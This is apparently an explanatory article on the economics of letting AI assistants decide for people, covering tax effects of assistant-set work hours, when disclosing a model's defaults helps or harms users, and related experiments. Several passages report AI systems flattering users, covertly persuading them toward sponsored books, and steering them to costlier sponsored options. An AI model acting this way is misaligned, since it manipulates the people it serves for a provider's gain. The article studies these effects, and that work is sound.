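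This reasoning fails when an assistant sets the hours. Suppose Ana and Ben each earn 25 dollars an hour and take home 15 after a 40% tax. Their assistants have them work the same number of hours. For Ana, the last hour is as unpleasant as losing 17.50 dollars, so she works too much. For Ben, it is as unpleasant as losing 12.50, so he would like to work more. If a small tax rise then leads both assistants to cut one hour, Ana gains 2.50 dollars from the change in hours and Ben loses 2.50, even though their tax records look the same.

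The paper calls income "welfare-opaque" when the same tax data are consistent with different effects on welfare. It proves that this can happen even between two economies where people have the same preferences, abilities and taxes, and only the rules by which AI agents choose differ. In the paper's laboratory runs, some models lengthened hours and others cut them, which suggests that real agents could differ in this way.

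The missing information changes the best tax rate. The paper adds one quantity to the usual formula, which it calls the execution wedge. In the example, this is the value to the worker of earning one more dollar before tax, after allowing for effort. It is −10 cents for Ana (−2.50 divided by 25) and +10 cents for Ben. If the usual formula gives a rate of t, and nothing else changes, the corrected rate is:

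corrected rate = t − (1 − t) × execution wedge

If t is 40%, the corrected rate is 46% when everyone is like Ana and 34% when everyone is like Ben. In a mixed population, the relevant wedge is an average that gives more weight to workers whose incomes respond more to taxes. A government that knows only a range for the wedge can still calculate a range for a reform's effect.

The state may also gain from the assistant's error. It collects 10 dollars in tax for each extra hour that Ana works, although she would be better off not working that hour. It loses the same amount for each of Ben's missing hours. A government that looked only at revenue would have no reason to object to assistants that overwork people.

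Platforms could change the result again by responding to the tax. Suppose a tax cut would make workers 100 dollars better off but also makes them more responsive to a platform's prompts to take on tasks. If the platform then prompts more, and this costs the workers 30 dollars, they gain only 70 dollars from the cut. It is unclear from the theory whether platforms would respond this way, since prompts might instead become less effective as take-home pay rises.

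These problems matter for tax policy only if many people let AI systems influence how much they work. They also arise only if workers don't correct the assistant's choices. Someone in Ana's position who understood what the assistant was doing could ask for fewer hours, but a worker who trusts that it shares their view of work and leisure may not.

The table lists who gains and loses, and under which conditions:

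| Party | Possible gain | Possible loss | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with near-average tastes | Suitable choices with little effort | Decisions they should have studied | They gain if the model's bias is small |
| Users with moderately unusual tastes | Saved effort | Choices that suit them less than habit would | They project their tastes, and studying is costly |
| Users who instruct agents poorly | Saved effort | Worse terms or no deal | The result depends on written instructions |
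| Naive users of a free assistant | No subscription fee | Worse deals | Commissions influence its recommendations |
| Sophisticated users of a free assistant | A service priced below cost | Effort spent checking offers | Many users are naive, and bad offers are easy to avoid |
| Recipients and trading partners | Money the user did not mean to give | Smaller gifts or failed deals | The direction depends on the model's default |
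| Providers | Commissions, and no spending on reducing bias | Profits lost to competition | They keep the profits if prices cannot fall below zero |
| People who do not delegate | Better offers from others' agents | Worse terms against stronger agents | The evidence for gains is weak |
| The state | Tax on excess hours | Tax on missing hours, and less reliable information for setting rates | Many workers let AI influence their hours |

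## What disclosure can and cannot correct in theory

Many of these losses arise because users don't know how a model chooses. An obvious remedy is disclosure of defaults, which means telling users, before they delegate, what a model tends to choose without specific instructions. In theory, disclosure corrects some mistakes but not others, and it can make a user worse off even when it is accurate.

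### Correcting beliefs about the average

In the delegation model, users foresee only a share r of the AI's bias, and publishing the AI's default raises r. Users with average tastes make no other error, so they always underestimate the loss from delegating. Any decision they take back after the disclosure is therefore one they should have kept, and even a partial correction cannot hurt them.

If an assistant always gives 30 dollars more than the average user wants, and loss is the square of the error, the loss is 900. A user who foresees 15% of this bias expects a loss of only 20. If disclosure raises that share to 50%, the expected loss rises to 225, and users for whom the burden of studying the charity is equivalent to a loss between 20 and 225 stop delegating. Users who find study very burdensome keep delegating until they foresee two thirds of the bias, because following habit would give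 them a loss of 400. Half-believed disclosure therefore does the least for people who have the most trouble deciding alone.

A published average can also mislead. If an assistant gives 30 dollars too much to half of all charities and 30 too little to the rest, its average gift matches what people would give, but the loss from delegating is 900. Users need to know the typical size of the gaps as well as the average.

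### Why the average leaves self-projection alone

A user can accept a published average and still expect the AI to lean toward their own values. The errors of generous and stingy users cancel out in a figure for the average user, so that figure can't show any one user that they are wrong.

Showing users the model's instructions may not help much, since participants in the prediction experiment had read them and projected anyway. He et al. leave open how to correct self-projection.

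Disclosing the average can even do harm by removing a useful doubt. Take the donor who wants to give 32 dollars more than average and finds study too much effort. With a little doubt about how generous the assistant is, this donor follows habit and loses only 400. If the provider truthfully announces that its assistant gives what the average person would, the doubt disappears, and the donor delegates to the assistant and loses 1,024.

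To change ρ, a provider would have to state how its assistant's choices vary between users, for example that it gives the same amount whoever asks. If the assistant adapts to its users, the provider would have to state by how much. A donor who wants to give 30 dollars more than average, and whose assistant moves halfway from the average toward that amount, loses 225 by delegating. If the donor believes the assistant doesn't adapt at all, they expect to lose 900 by delegating, so they follow habit instead and lose 400.

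### When correcting one of two errors hurts

Users who make both errors can be right by accident, as in this example, which is a calculation from the delegation model, not an experimental result. One unit is again 20 dollars, σ is 1, and the assistant always gives 1.2 units more than the average user wants. Users have r = 0.15 and ρ = 0.4, and can study the problem at a cost of 0.1.

A donor with θ = 2 wants to give 40 dollars more than average. Before disclosure, this donor expects the assistant to give only about 20 dollars more. Delegating would then mean an expected loss of 1.04, so they study the charity instead and lose 0.1. The provider then discloses that its assistant gives 24 dollars more than the average user wants. The donor believes this (r = 1) but still expects the assistant to add another 16 dollars to match their values, for the full 40 they want. They delegate, get a gift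 that is 16 dollars too small, and lose 0.64 rather than 0.1.

The same disclosure affects other users differently:

| User's taste (θ) | Expected loss before | Expected loss after | True loss from delegating | Change in behavior | Effect on the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.61 | 3.24 | 4.84 | None, studies | None |
| 0 | 0.03 | 1.44 | 1.44 | Stops delegating | Gains 1.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.49 | Stops delegating | Gains 0.39 |
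| 1 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.04 | None, studies | None |
| 2 | 1.04 | 0 | 0.64 | Starts delegating | Loses 0.54 |
| 2.5 | 1.74 | 0.09 | 1.69 | Starts delegating | Loses 1.59 |

Disclosure helps users near the average, who had expected the assistant to suit them. It hurts users whose tastes lean the same way as the model's but are more extreme, because they learn which way the model leans and overestimate how far. If tastes vary across users as much as ideal actions vary across problems, about 39% of users gain and 6% lose, and the total gain is about 13 times the total loss. The harm is therefore a weak argument against disclosure, though it is a strong reason to check how disclosure affects users with unusual tastes.

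Whether disclosure hurts also depends on the cost of the alternative to delegating. If study cost the donor with θ = 2 more than 0.64, delegating would be the right choice, and disclosure would lead them to make it.

Correcting self-projection alone can backfire too. Suppose the assistant always gives 40 dollars more than the average user wants, and one donor wants exactly that amount. Studying the problem costs 0.9. With both errors, the donor expects to lose only 0.81 by delegating, so they delegate and get exactly the gift they want. If the donor learns only that the assistant doesn't adapt to its users, the expected loss from delegating rises to 2.89, so they study the problem instead. If they also learned the assistant's bias, they would delegate.

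The two errors can also cancel when users edit the assistant's proposals. The donor with θ = 2 in the table would add about 20 dollars to each proposal before disclosure and end up 4.40 dollars too high. After learning the average, they would add nothing and end up 16 dollars too low.

### Telling cursed users what an offer implies

The form of the statement matters for cursed users, who overlook what they could infer from an offer. In the earlier example, an assistant makes most of its offers when its provider's interests conflict with the user's, and fully cursed users accept them at a loss.

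Disclosing that interests conflict in half of tasks changes nothing, because the user already knows this and fails only to connect it with the offers. If the provider discloses that three in four of its offers come when interests conflict, the user no longer has to make that inference, and anyone who believes the disclosure and uses it will decline the offers.

Publishing the rule behind the offers falls somewhere in between, since users must still combine the rule with the frequency of conflicts. There is reason to doubt that users would do this, because buyers in Holt and Sherman's takeover game knew the seller's strategy and still made cursed offers.

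The same kind of statement can also encourage users to accept good offers. A cursed user who would have turned down the helpful assistant will accept after learning that three in four of its offers come when its interests match the user's.

A provider might respond by having its assistant offer more often when interests agree, but only just often enough for informed users to accept. Accepting would then leave users no better or worse off on average, so disclosure would end their losses without giving them any of the gains from delegating.

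### Why providers might disclose without being told to

A classic argument holds that governments don't need to require disclosure, because buyers will take a seller's silence as bad news. Suppose four providers have assistants with biases of 0, 10, 20 and 30 dollars, so that an average user loses 0, 100, 400 or 900 by delegating. If all four stay silent, users expect the average loss of 350. The two best providers gain by publishing their figures. Users then expect a loss of 650 from the other two, so the provider with a loss of 400 publishes as well. Only the worst provider stays silent, and users can infer that its loss is 900.

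*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves that a salesman who can hide facts about a product but cannot lie about them will hide nothing that matters. He will correct any belief that the product is worse than it is, because he can prove the truth. Buyers' beliefs are right on average, so if they are never worse than the truth, they can't be better than the truth either. Milgrom credits essentially the same argument to a 1980 paper by Sanford Grossman.

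The proof assumes that buyers can tell when the salesman is holding something back and can absorb everything he reports. Milgrom shows that if buyers can take in only a few facts, the salesman may report just the most favorable ones. Sophisticated buyers then assume that the rest are no better than the worst fact he reported. A provider that had tested its assistant on 20 kinds of decision might likewise publish the three where the assistant matched people best, and a less careful user could take those three as typical.

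Users also rank model defaults differently. A generous default attracts some users and repels others, so a provider may not know whether publishing it would win or lose customers.

The argument fails most clearly with naive readers. Fully cursed users treat a silent provider as average, so in the example they expect a loss of 350 from it. The providers with losses of 400 and 900 then both do better by staying silent. Ispano and Schwardmann (2021), in *Cursed Consumers and the Effectiveness of Consumer Protection Policies*, cite a study in which salad dressing producers left the fat content off the label if it was high enough.

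Ispano and Schwardmann show that a partial remedy for this failure can make matters worse when two firms compete, even though the failure seems to justify mandatory disclosure. In their model, a product is either good or worthless, and some buyers are fully cursed while the rest are sophisticated. In an example built on their assumptions, the good product is worth 100 dollars, 60% of products are good, and production costs nothing. One firm has a good product and discloses this, while its rival has a worthless one and stays silent. Cursed buyers think the silent firm's product is worth 60 dollars.

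If 70% of buyers are cursed, the good firm charges 40 dollars to win them over, and everyone buys the good product. If a campaign reduces the cursed share to 30%, the good firm can earn more by charging sophisticated buyers 100 dollars, so it never charges less than 70. Its rival can then sell a worthless product to the remaining cursed buyers for about 30 dollars. If nobody is cursed, everyone buys the good product but pays the full 100 dollars. Correcting everyone's beliefs prevents bad purchases but can leave buyers worse off because they pay higher prices.

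In the model, these policies never hurt consumers when there is a single seller. With two sellers, they do so only if prices rise once buyers become harder to fool, which is less likely if competing assistants are all decent or a regulator limits prices. The model also leaves out the other reason a competitor might stay silent, which is that informing naive customers may earn it nothing.

### When sophisticated users lose too

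Disclosing an adviser's bias can hurt users even if they reason perfectly. *When mandatory disclosure hurts* (Li and Madarasz, 2008) compares requiring an informed adviser to reveal their bias with leaving users to infer it from the advice. In many scenarios, both the user and the adviser do better without the requirement.

A version of the charity example shows how this can happen. Only the adviser knows the right gift, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 dollars. The adviser would like the user to give 20 dollars more than that or 20 dollars less, with equal chance. Nobody can verify the advice. Standard theory then gives these average losses:

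| | User's loss | Adviser's loss |
|---|---|---|
| User knows the direction of the bias | 608 | 1,008 |
| User does not know the direction | 392 | 456 |

Like the manager who asks a subordinate for the number, a user who knows that the adviser wants larger gifts learns only whether the right gift is above or below 10 dollars. If the user doesn't know the direction, an adviser who wants larger gifts recommends a high one whenever the right gift is above 30 dollars, and an adviser who wants smaller gifts does so only when it is above 70. The user gives 71 dollars after a high recommendation and 29 after a low one. Both recommendations are now informative, because the user cannot tell which way to correct them and the two kinds of exaggeration partly offset each other.

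With a bias of 30 dollars, disclosure would end useful communication. The user would lose 833, the same as with no adviser, compared with 577 if the direction of the bias stayed hidden.

The result depends on several assumptions. In *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (Li and Liu, 2022), it holds for both sides when the user does not know the direction of the bias, the bias is not too large, every state of the world is equally likely, losses are quadratic, and the adviser is perfectly informed and can say anything without penalty. *Communicating Bias* (Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar, 2024) adds that the user must dislike large errors enough. *To Disclose or Not to Disclose* (Li, 2003) also assumes that the user does not know the direction of the bias, and finds that disclosure never benefits either side.

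It is realistic to assume that users don't know the direction of an AI's bias. In the working-hours experiment, the platform's interest in more work didn't reliably predict whether a model would lengthen or shorten hours. But the theoretical result holds only if the adviser adjusts its recommendations to how much users discount them. A model with a fixed default doesn't do this, although a provider might produce a similar effect by training its model to give advice that users accept.

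The result also concerns users who ask for advice and then decide for themselves. A user who can delegate can instead use the disclosure to set a ceiling, as Holmström's manager does. Here the ceiling is 80 dollars, and the average loss is about 293, lower than the 392 from advice of unknown bias. Disclosure can therefore help users who delegate within limits, even though it can hurt those who only take advice.

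Li and Liu study advisers who can withhold information but cannot lie, and who may know nothing. Disclosing the adviser's bias helps if the adviser always knows the answer, because the adviser can't exploit silence as easily when the user knows about the bias. But disclosure hurts if the bias is small and the adviser is often uninformed. For example, a user who knows that the adviser prefers larger gifts takes silence as a hint that the right gift is small, even when the adviser doesn't know the right amount.

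But the harm can be tiny. If gifts range from 0 to 100 dollars, the bias is 10 dollars and the adviser knows the answer half the time, silence leads the user to give 48 dollars instead of 50. By the model's formulas, the average loss rises only from 430 to 432.

Users must also be able to trust the disclosure. Bhattacharjee and colleagues find that a lone adviser will not honestly reveal their bias if nobody can check it, while two advisers competing to be hired sometimes will. Users may need to be similarly cautious about a provider's unaudited account of its model's values.

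### What a useful disclosure would contain

A user deciding whether to delegate needs to know how far the assistant's choices are from their own. The most direct way for a provider to disclose this would be to ask new users to make a few sample decisions, then show them what the assistant would have chosen in the same cases. The donor with θ = 2 would see that the assistant's gifts are 16 dollars smaller than their own and would keep studying charities. Because this disclosure corrects r and ρ together, it avoids the harm from correcting only one.

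Such a preview takes effort, and the sample cases must resemble the real ones, since small changes in a task can alter what a model chooses. It also wouldn't reveal why the assistant offers to act on some tasks and not others. A general notice would need at least three kinds of information:

| Information | Belief it corrects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Size and direction of the gap between the model and people, for each kind of decision | r | "On donations, our assistant typically gives 24 dollars more than people do." |
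| How much the choice depends on the user | ρ | "It gives the same amount whoever asks." |
| How often offers come when interests conflict | χ | "Three in four of our offers come when we earn more if you lose." |

Someone other than the provider should choose which decisions to test, because a provider that chooses them can report only the favorable ones. The third kind of information should appear next to each offer, because users are more likely to apply it there than at sign-up. The provider would also have to repeat the measurements for each new model.

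## What disclosure has done in practice

Professional bodies and lawmakers required auditors, stock analysts and doctors to disclose their conflicts of interest long before AI assistants existed. Experiments on such disclosures have had mixed results, and some disclosures failed for reasons that the delegation model leaves out.

### Advisers who exaggerate more

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse without making people discount it enough. Cain's dissertation of the same title details the experiment, in which 147 students acted as advisers or estimators for six jars of coins worth between $10 and $27. Advisers examined each jar closely, while estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away, received an adviser's suggested value, and earned more for accurate guesses.

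In one group, advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate. In the other two groups, they earned more when the guess was too high, and in one of those two, a note under each suggestion disclosed this incentive. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| Averages in dollars | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's own estimate | 15.62 | 16.79 | 16.95 |
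| Adviser's suggestion | 16.48 | 20.16 | 24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | 14.21 | 16.81 | 18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | 5.25 | 5.14 | 6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | 1.64 | 1.59 | 1.25 |

Advisers with a hidden conflict of interest suggested about 3 dollars more than they thought a jar was worth, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested about 7 dollars more. Disclosure raised suggestions by 4 dollars, but estimators discounted them by only about 2.50 dollars more, a difference that could be due to chance. Estimators also earned less when the conflict was disclosed, though this result was just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.052).

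People tended to undervalue the jars, so exaggerated advice sometimes brought their guesses closer to the truth. A second experiment, with 261 people and four real houses, avoided this problem. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand. Advisers suggested prices averaging about $204,000 without a conflict, $236,000 with a hidden one and $255,000 with a disclosed one. This time, estimators discounted the advice significantly more when they knew about the conflict, but disclosure affected payoffs much as it had with the jars.

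Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, study two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosure. Advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discounting they expect from clients. They may also feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. In one survey, people thought it less unethical for an adviser to overstate the number of jelly beans in a jar if the other person knew the adviser would earn a bonus for it.

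An AI model with a fixed default would not change its behavior in either way in response to disclosure, but a model whose instructions mention the disclosure might.

The clients' difficulty is more likely to carry over to AI. In another experiment in Cain's dissertation, 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some were warned that the suggestion came from someone who wanted a high answer, or a low one. The suggestions strongly affected the students' answers, but the warnings had no significant effect. A donor who knows that an assistant tends to suggest high amounts may therefore still give too much after it suggests 80 dollars.

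Some laboratory studies have found that disclosure works. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of these studies made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying on purpose. An AI's default behavior involves no lie, so the experiments with less encouraging results are probably the better guide.

### When disclosure draws attention to the wrong thing

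Even when nobody exaggerates, an accurate disclosure can lead people to worse choices. In 2002 the US housing department proposed that mortgage brokers disclose what lenders pay them for arranging loans at higher interest rates. *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition* (Lacko and Pappalardo, 2004), a study by two Federal Trade Commission economists, tested three versions of the disclosure on about 500 people who had recently taken out a mortgage.

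Each participant compared the costs of two hypothetical loans, one from a broker and one from a direct lender, though the forms did not identify them as such. For three of the five groups, the form for the broker's loan also showed how much the broker would be paid. When the broker's loan was cheaper, about 90% of people who saw no disclosure recognized this, compared with 63 to 72% of those who saw one. Between 16 and 27% of those who saw a disclosure chose the more expensive loan, compared with at most 3% of the others.

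When both loans cost the same, almost everyone who didn't see the disclosure recognized this, but only about half of those who saw it did. Most of the people who saw it and thought one loan was cheaper thought it was the direct lender's, probably because they treated the broker's payment as an extra cost. The forms were simpler than real ones, so these figures apply to people who notice the disclosure.

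The disclosure put brokers at a disadvantage because lenders didn't have to make one. Similarly, if one AI provider published how far its assistant departs from people's own choices and a competitor with a larger gap stayed silent, users might penalize the provider that disclosed, as these borrowers did. In the classic argument for voluntary disclosure, users would instead take the competitor's silence as bad news.

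People did better with information about what they would pay. According to the FTC, a later study by Lacko and Pappalardo found that better disclosure forms could significantly help consumers recognize loan costs. The comparable information about an AI assistant is what it would do with the user's money. How much its provider earns matters less to the user, unless it helps them predict what the assistant would do.

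### Where disclosure worked

Payday loans, which are small loans due on the borrower's next payday, are a good test of disclosure because borrowers often renew them and the fees add up. In *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing*, Bertrand and Morse (2011) ran an experiment with customers at 77 stores in 11 US states. A comparison group received the lender's standard envelope, and the others received one of three kinds of additional information.

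The most effective version showed how the fees add up in dollars when a borrower keeps renewing the loan. It reduced the number of new payday loans by 11% over the next four months. The amount borrowed per pay cycle fell by $55, or 23%, according to J-PAL's *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing in the United States*. Comparing the loan's annual interest rate with those of other loans reduced borrowing by 16%, and showing how often people renew reduced it by 12%. These borrowers responded to the relevant cost, though borrowing less isn't always better for someone who needs the money.

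Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014) review many such studies in *Disclosure*. All three favor disclosure, but they conclude that it often has little effect on the people it is meant for. It tends to work better when it is simple and makes alternatives easy to compare. In one experiment, some older Americans received a letter comparing what different Medicare drug plans would cost them. Of these, 28% switched plans, compared with 17% of the others, and the recipients' predicted costs fell by about $100 a year.

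Personalized information doesn't always change behavior. Parents in Mexico judged their children's weight more accurately after receiving information about it, but the researchers found no significant change in the families' behavior. The Medicare letter may have worked better because it pointed to a cheaper plan that the reader could simply choose. An AI notice would similarly need to come with an easy way to act on it, such as a field where users can enter the gift size they prefer.

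Disclosure can also work by changing what providers do. After Los Angeles restaurants began displaying hygiene grades, customers used the grades and restaurants became cleaner. Fast-food chains in areas with calorie labels added healthier main dishes, although most studies found little or no effect on what customers ordered. Loewenstein and colleagues suspect that companies overestimate how attentive customers are.

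AI developers might likewise change their models' defaults once they had to publish them, even if few users read the figures. But people disagree about how much to give to charity, whereas everyone wants a clean kitchen. Public pressure would most likely move defaults toward the average user's preferences, which would reduce model bias but would not help users with unusual preferences.

The review also describes several experiments by Sah and colleagues in which clients who learned of a human adviser's conflict of interest trusted the adviser less but felt more pressure to follow the advice. They didn't want to imply that the adviser was corrupt, or they felt the adviser was asking for a favor. This pressure may be weaker with AI because few people are likely to worry about offending a donation assistant, though nobody knows how far this extends to chatbots that users treat as friends.

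### Telling users about a model's values

In the experiment closest to disclosing an AI's values, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues asked 149 people in India and the United States to write two short texts each while GPT-4o suggested how to continue (*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, 2026). Some participants first saw a chart of GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from an international survey of values, including how important family, work and religion are.

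AI suggestions made up 36% of the text when people saw no chart of the AI's survey answers and 24% when they saw it at the start. Two other groups took the survey themselves before seeing the AI's answers, either alone or next to their own. Suggestions also made up less of their texts, but these differences could be due to chance. On average, the three groups that saw the AI's answers relied on suggestions 20% less than the group that didn't.

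Showing people a direct comparison between the AI's values and their own worked no better in this study than showing the AI's values alone, although in theory the comparison should be the most useful. The groups of 34 to 40 people were too small to rule out a moderate advantage. The evidence for the main effect is also weaker than it looks, because the analysis treated each person's two texts as independent observations.

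Most of the AI's suggestions were unrelated to the values in the chart, so participants may have become warier of the AI in general rather than better at telling which suggestions suited them. People whose answers differed more from the AI's did use fewer suggestions, which is encouraging, but they may have differed from other participants in other ways. A donor needs to know when an assistant's choices suit them, and general wariness could lead them to reject good ones.

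*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found no detectable effect from telling people what an AI typically does. In one experiment, 669 people wrote paragraphs about political questions and then received AI versions to edit. Some saw a pop-up message about the AI's typical effects, such as making the writer's opinion seem more extreme. Without a message, writers edited 23% of the AI's paragraphs and preferred the AI's version to their own 58% of the time. None of the messages reliably changed either figure.

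These writers may not have been mistaken, since they could read the paragraph and many may have accepted some exaggeration in return for clearer writing. A donor who delegates doesn't see the gift before the assistant sends it, so a description of the assistant's habits could matter more to that donor.

Changing the language that companies and journalists use about AI looks less promising. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 718 people articles about language models or recommendation systems, with or without words that suggest human qualities. The wording made little or no difference to their views on issues like AI safety and who is responsible for harm. Another 97 people read explicit warnings about AI's dangers, and their views shifted. The study didn't ask people to predict an AI's choices, but it suggests that a clear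 statement of fact would do more than replacing "thinks" with "computes".

### Warnings about flattery and sponsors

Warnings can lower people's trust in an AI without reducing its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o that always took their side. They saw either a banner above the chat with one of three messages or no banner.

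Telling people that the chatbot was "AI, not human" had no detectable effect. A warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong reduced trust in its morality by 0.18 standard deviations and willingness to use it again by 0.15. But people who saw the warning were about as sure they had been right as those who saw no message, and no more willing to make amends. A third message, which added that such agreement can harm relationships, did no better.

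Ibrahim and colleagues warn that such labels could give a false sense of protection. The result is slightly more hopeful for delegation, because someone who doesn't return to an assistant can't delegate to it. But those who do return may still be misled, since a general warning doesn't specify which decisions they should make themselves.

Advertising makes disclosure more pressing. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. It also describes earlier research in which most of 23 models, when gently prompted to do so, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. *LLMAdBench* (2026) notes that few researchers have systematically studied how disclosing advertisements in AI answers affects people.

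One of the few large experiments is *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, in which 2,012 frequent readers of e-books each picked a book to keep. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Readers used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot based on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5:

| How readers found books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
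|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22% | 3% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 27% | 4% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade | 61% | 18% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% | 35% |
| Chatbot that persuaded covertly | 41% | 10% |

The share choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels together, a difference that could be due to chance. By a rough calculation, the true reduction could be as large as about 12 points, which would still leave the share far above the 20% expected from random choice.

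Many readers may simply have liked the book. They could exchange it for 1 dollar, and those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept theirs about as often as the others. But after the researchers explained the experiment and named the sponsored books, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points. It fell just as much among readers who had seen labels on the sponsored books all along. The labels therefore didn't have the same effect as a full explanation.

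### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have told people how generous, cautious or patient an AI tends to be and then let them decide whether to delegate. Two studies from November 2026 come close. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, participants saw sample answers from three AI advisers before considering new tasks. They turned down all three advisers 12% of the time when the task was to give advice and 38% when it was to act. Because everyone saw the sample answers, the study can't show whether they helped. The new tasks were also hypothetical.

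*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) studied a real decision about giving. Some of its 572 participants only gave advice. The others talked to ChatGPT-5.5, one of these human advisers or nobody, then decided how to split the money if they won a lottery. Neither kind of advice changed their decisions. Participants knew when they were talking to an AI, but the researchers didn't tell them how much the AI would give, and participants couldn't let it decide for them.

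The model of He and colleagues suggests how to design the missing test. Participants would first make their own choices about giving, risk and waiting, with real money at stake. They would then face new problems in which one important fact is hidden, such as how much a sponsor adds to each dollar they give. For each problem they could decide by habit, do a tedious task to uncover the fact, or let an AI that knows it choose for them. Before deciding, they would see one of the following, at random:

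- no information about the AI
- a general warning that its values may differ from theirs
- its average choice next to the average person's, for each kind of problem
- the same averages, with a statement of how far the AI adapts to its user
- its choices next to their own from the first part

At the end, participants would learn the hidden facts and choose again. These choices would show how much each person had lost by delegating, or would have lost if they had delegated.

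A good notice would lead people to delegate more when the AI suits them and less when it doesn't. Total delegation would be a poor measure of this, because a notice that made everyone delegate less would protect some people but deprive others of useful help, just as the mortgage disclosure steered people away from cheaper loans. The general warning is included to test whether specific figures help people decide when to delegate better than mere caution does. Participants should also predict the AI's choices after reading the notice, to separate people who ignored or disbelieved it from those who believed it but didn't act on it.

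The experiment would have to be large because few users are likely to be hurt. In the earlier calculation, publishing only the average hurt about 6% of users, all with unusual tastes, so a group of 300 would contain about 18 such users. Researchers could use the first part of the experiment to find people with unusual tastes and invite more of them to continue.

### What developers publish

AI developers already publish a good deal about their models, but little of it would help a donor decide whether to delegate. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models describe how each company wants its models to behave, including principles such as honesty, avoiding harm and respect for what users want. A donor who reads these documents learns that the assistant should try to follow the donor's wishes, but not how much it gives when the donor hasn't expressed any.

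A developer's stated intentions are also weak evidence of how a model behaves. Röttger and colleagues added a 113-word instruction telling an AI to preserve the writer's position on an issue, but the instruction did not reliably stop the AI from making writers seem more extreme.

The same problem limits what users can learn from system prompts. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its own chat apps, but a company that builds a product on another developer's model can write its own prompt and keep it private. Even a published prompt may mislead users. In the working-hours experiment, one model mostly cut hours when it was told in its prompt that the platform wanted more work.

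System cards, the reports that developers issue with new models, are more useful because they contain measurements. They mostly cover a model's abilities, its potential for misuse and behavior such as deception. Similar tests could show how a model divides money or chooses between investments, but system cards don't routinely include such results.

Few users are likely to read documents of this length. Loewenstein and colleagues make the same point about website privacy notices, and suggest publishing information in a standard format that other organizations can turn into something usable. Researchers have begun to produce suitable data for AI. For example, Fish and colleagues' measurements of attitudes to risk could form the basis of a simple comparison of assistants, if someone kept it up to date.

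### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, to keep technical documentation that regulators can request, give information to companies that build products on their models, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

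Most of this information goes to regulators and other businesses. The public can read the summary of training data, but it doesn't show how a model will choose. The Act also requires chatbot providers to tell users they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A notice of this kind had no detectable effect in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. A provider could meet all these duties without measuring how generous or cautious its model is.

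Under US federal purchasing rules, agencies request documentation only from companies that sell to the government. A July 2025 executive order requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. A December 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office directs agencies to request documents such as system cards and acceptable-use policies, along with guidance for users and a way for them to report problems. These users are mainly government staff, and the order addresses political slant, not how a model handles risk or money. Agencies could still request measurements of these behaviors when they buy a model, and the supplier could then publish them at little extra cost.

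## Remedies that do not depend on the user's beliefs

Disclosure helps only users who read it, believe it and act on it. Other measures can reduce the harm even if users still expect the AI to share their values. An assistant can learn from its user's choices or ask before it acts, limits can restrict the range of its decisions, and the law can make its provider pay for some of the harm the mismatch causes. All of these take someone's time or money, and users who think the assistant already suits them have little reason to request them.

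### Learning from choices

An assistant can learn its user's tastes, which makes the user's belief in shared values truer instead of correcting it. To compare choices with written instructions, Ellis and Huang had 267 US participants choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then write instructions for an agent that would make similar choices for them. The researchers gave the choices to one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 and the instructions to another. Participants then made 13 new choices, without knowing that these would serve as the test.

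| What the agent had | Share of new choices it matched |
|---|---|
| No information about the participant | 65% |
| Two choices from easy problems | 68% |
| The participant's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Two choices worked as well as the written instructions, but only if they came from harder problems. In an easy problem one lottery is clearly better, so almost everyone picks it and the choice reveals little.

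Even with 13 choices, an agent did only 9 percentage points better than with no information. The AI's reasoning was probably not the main obstacle, because a standard economic model fitted to the same choices matched 75%. People also choose somewhat inconsistently, so no agent could match every choice.

Written instructions did worse than choices mainly because people left out useful information. People's instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for the AI's. Written instructions still worked better for 28% of participants, while choices worked better for 46% and the two tied for the rest.

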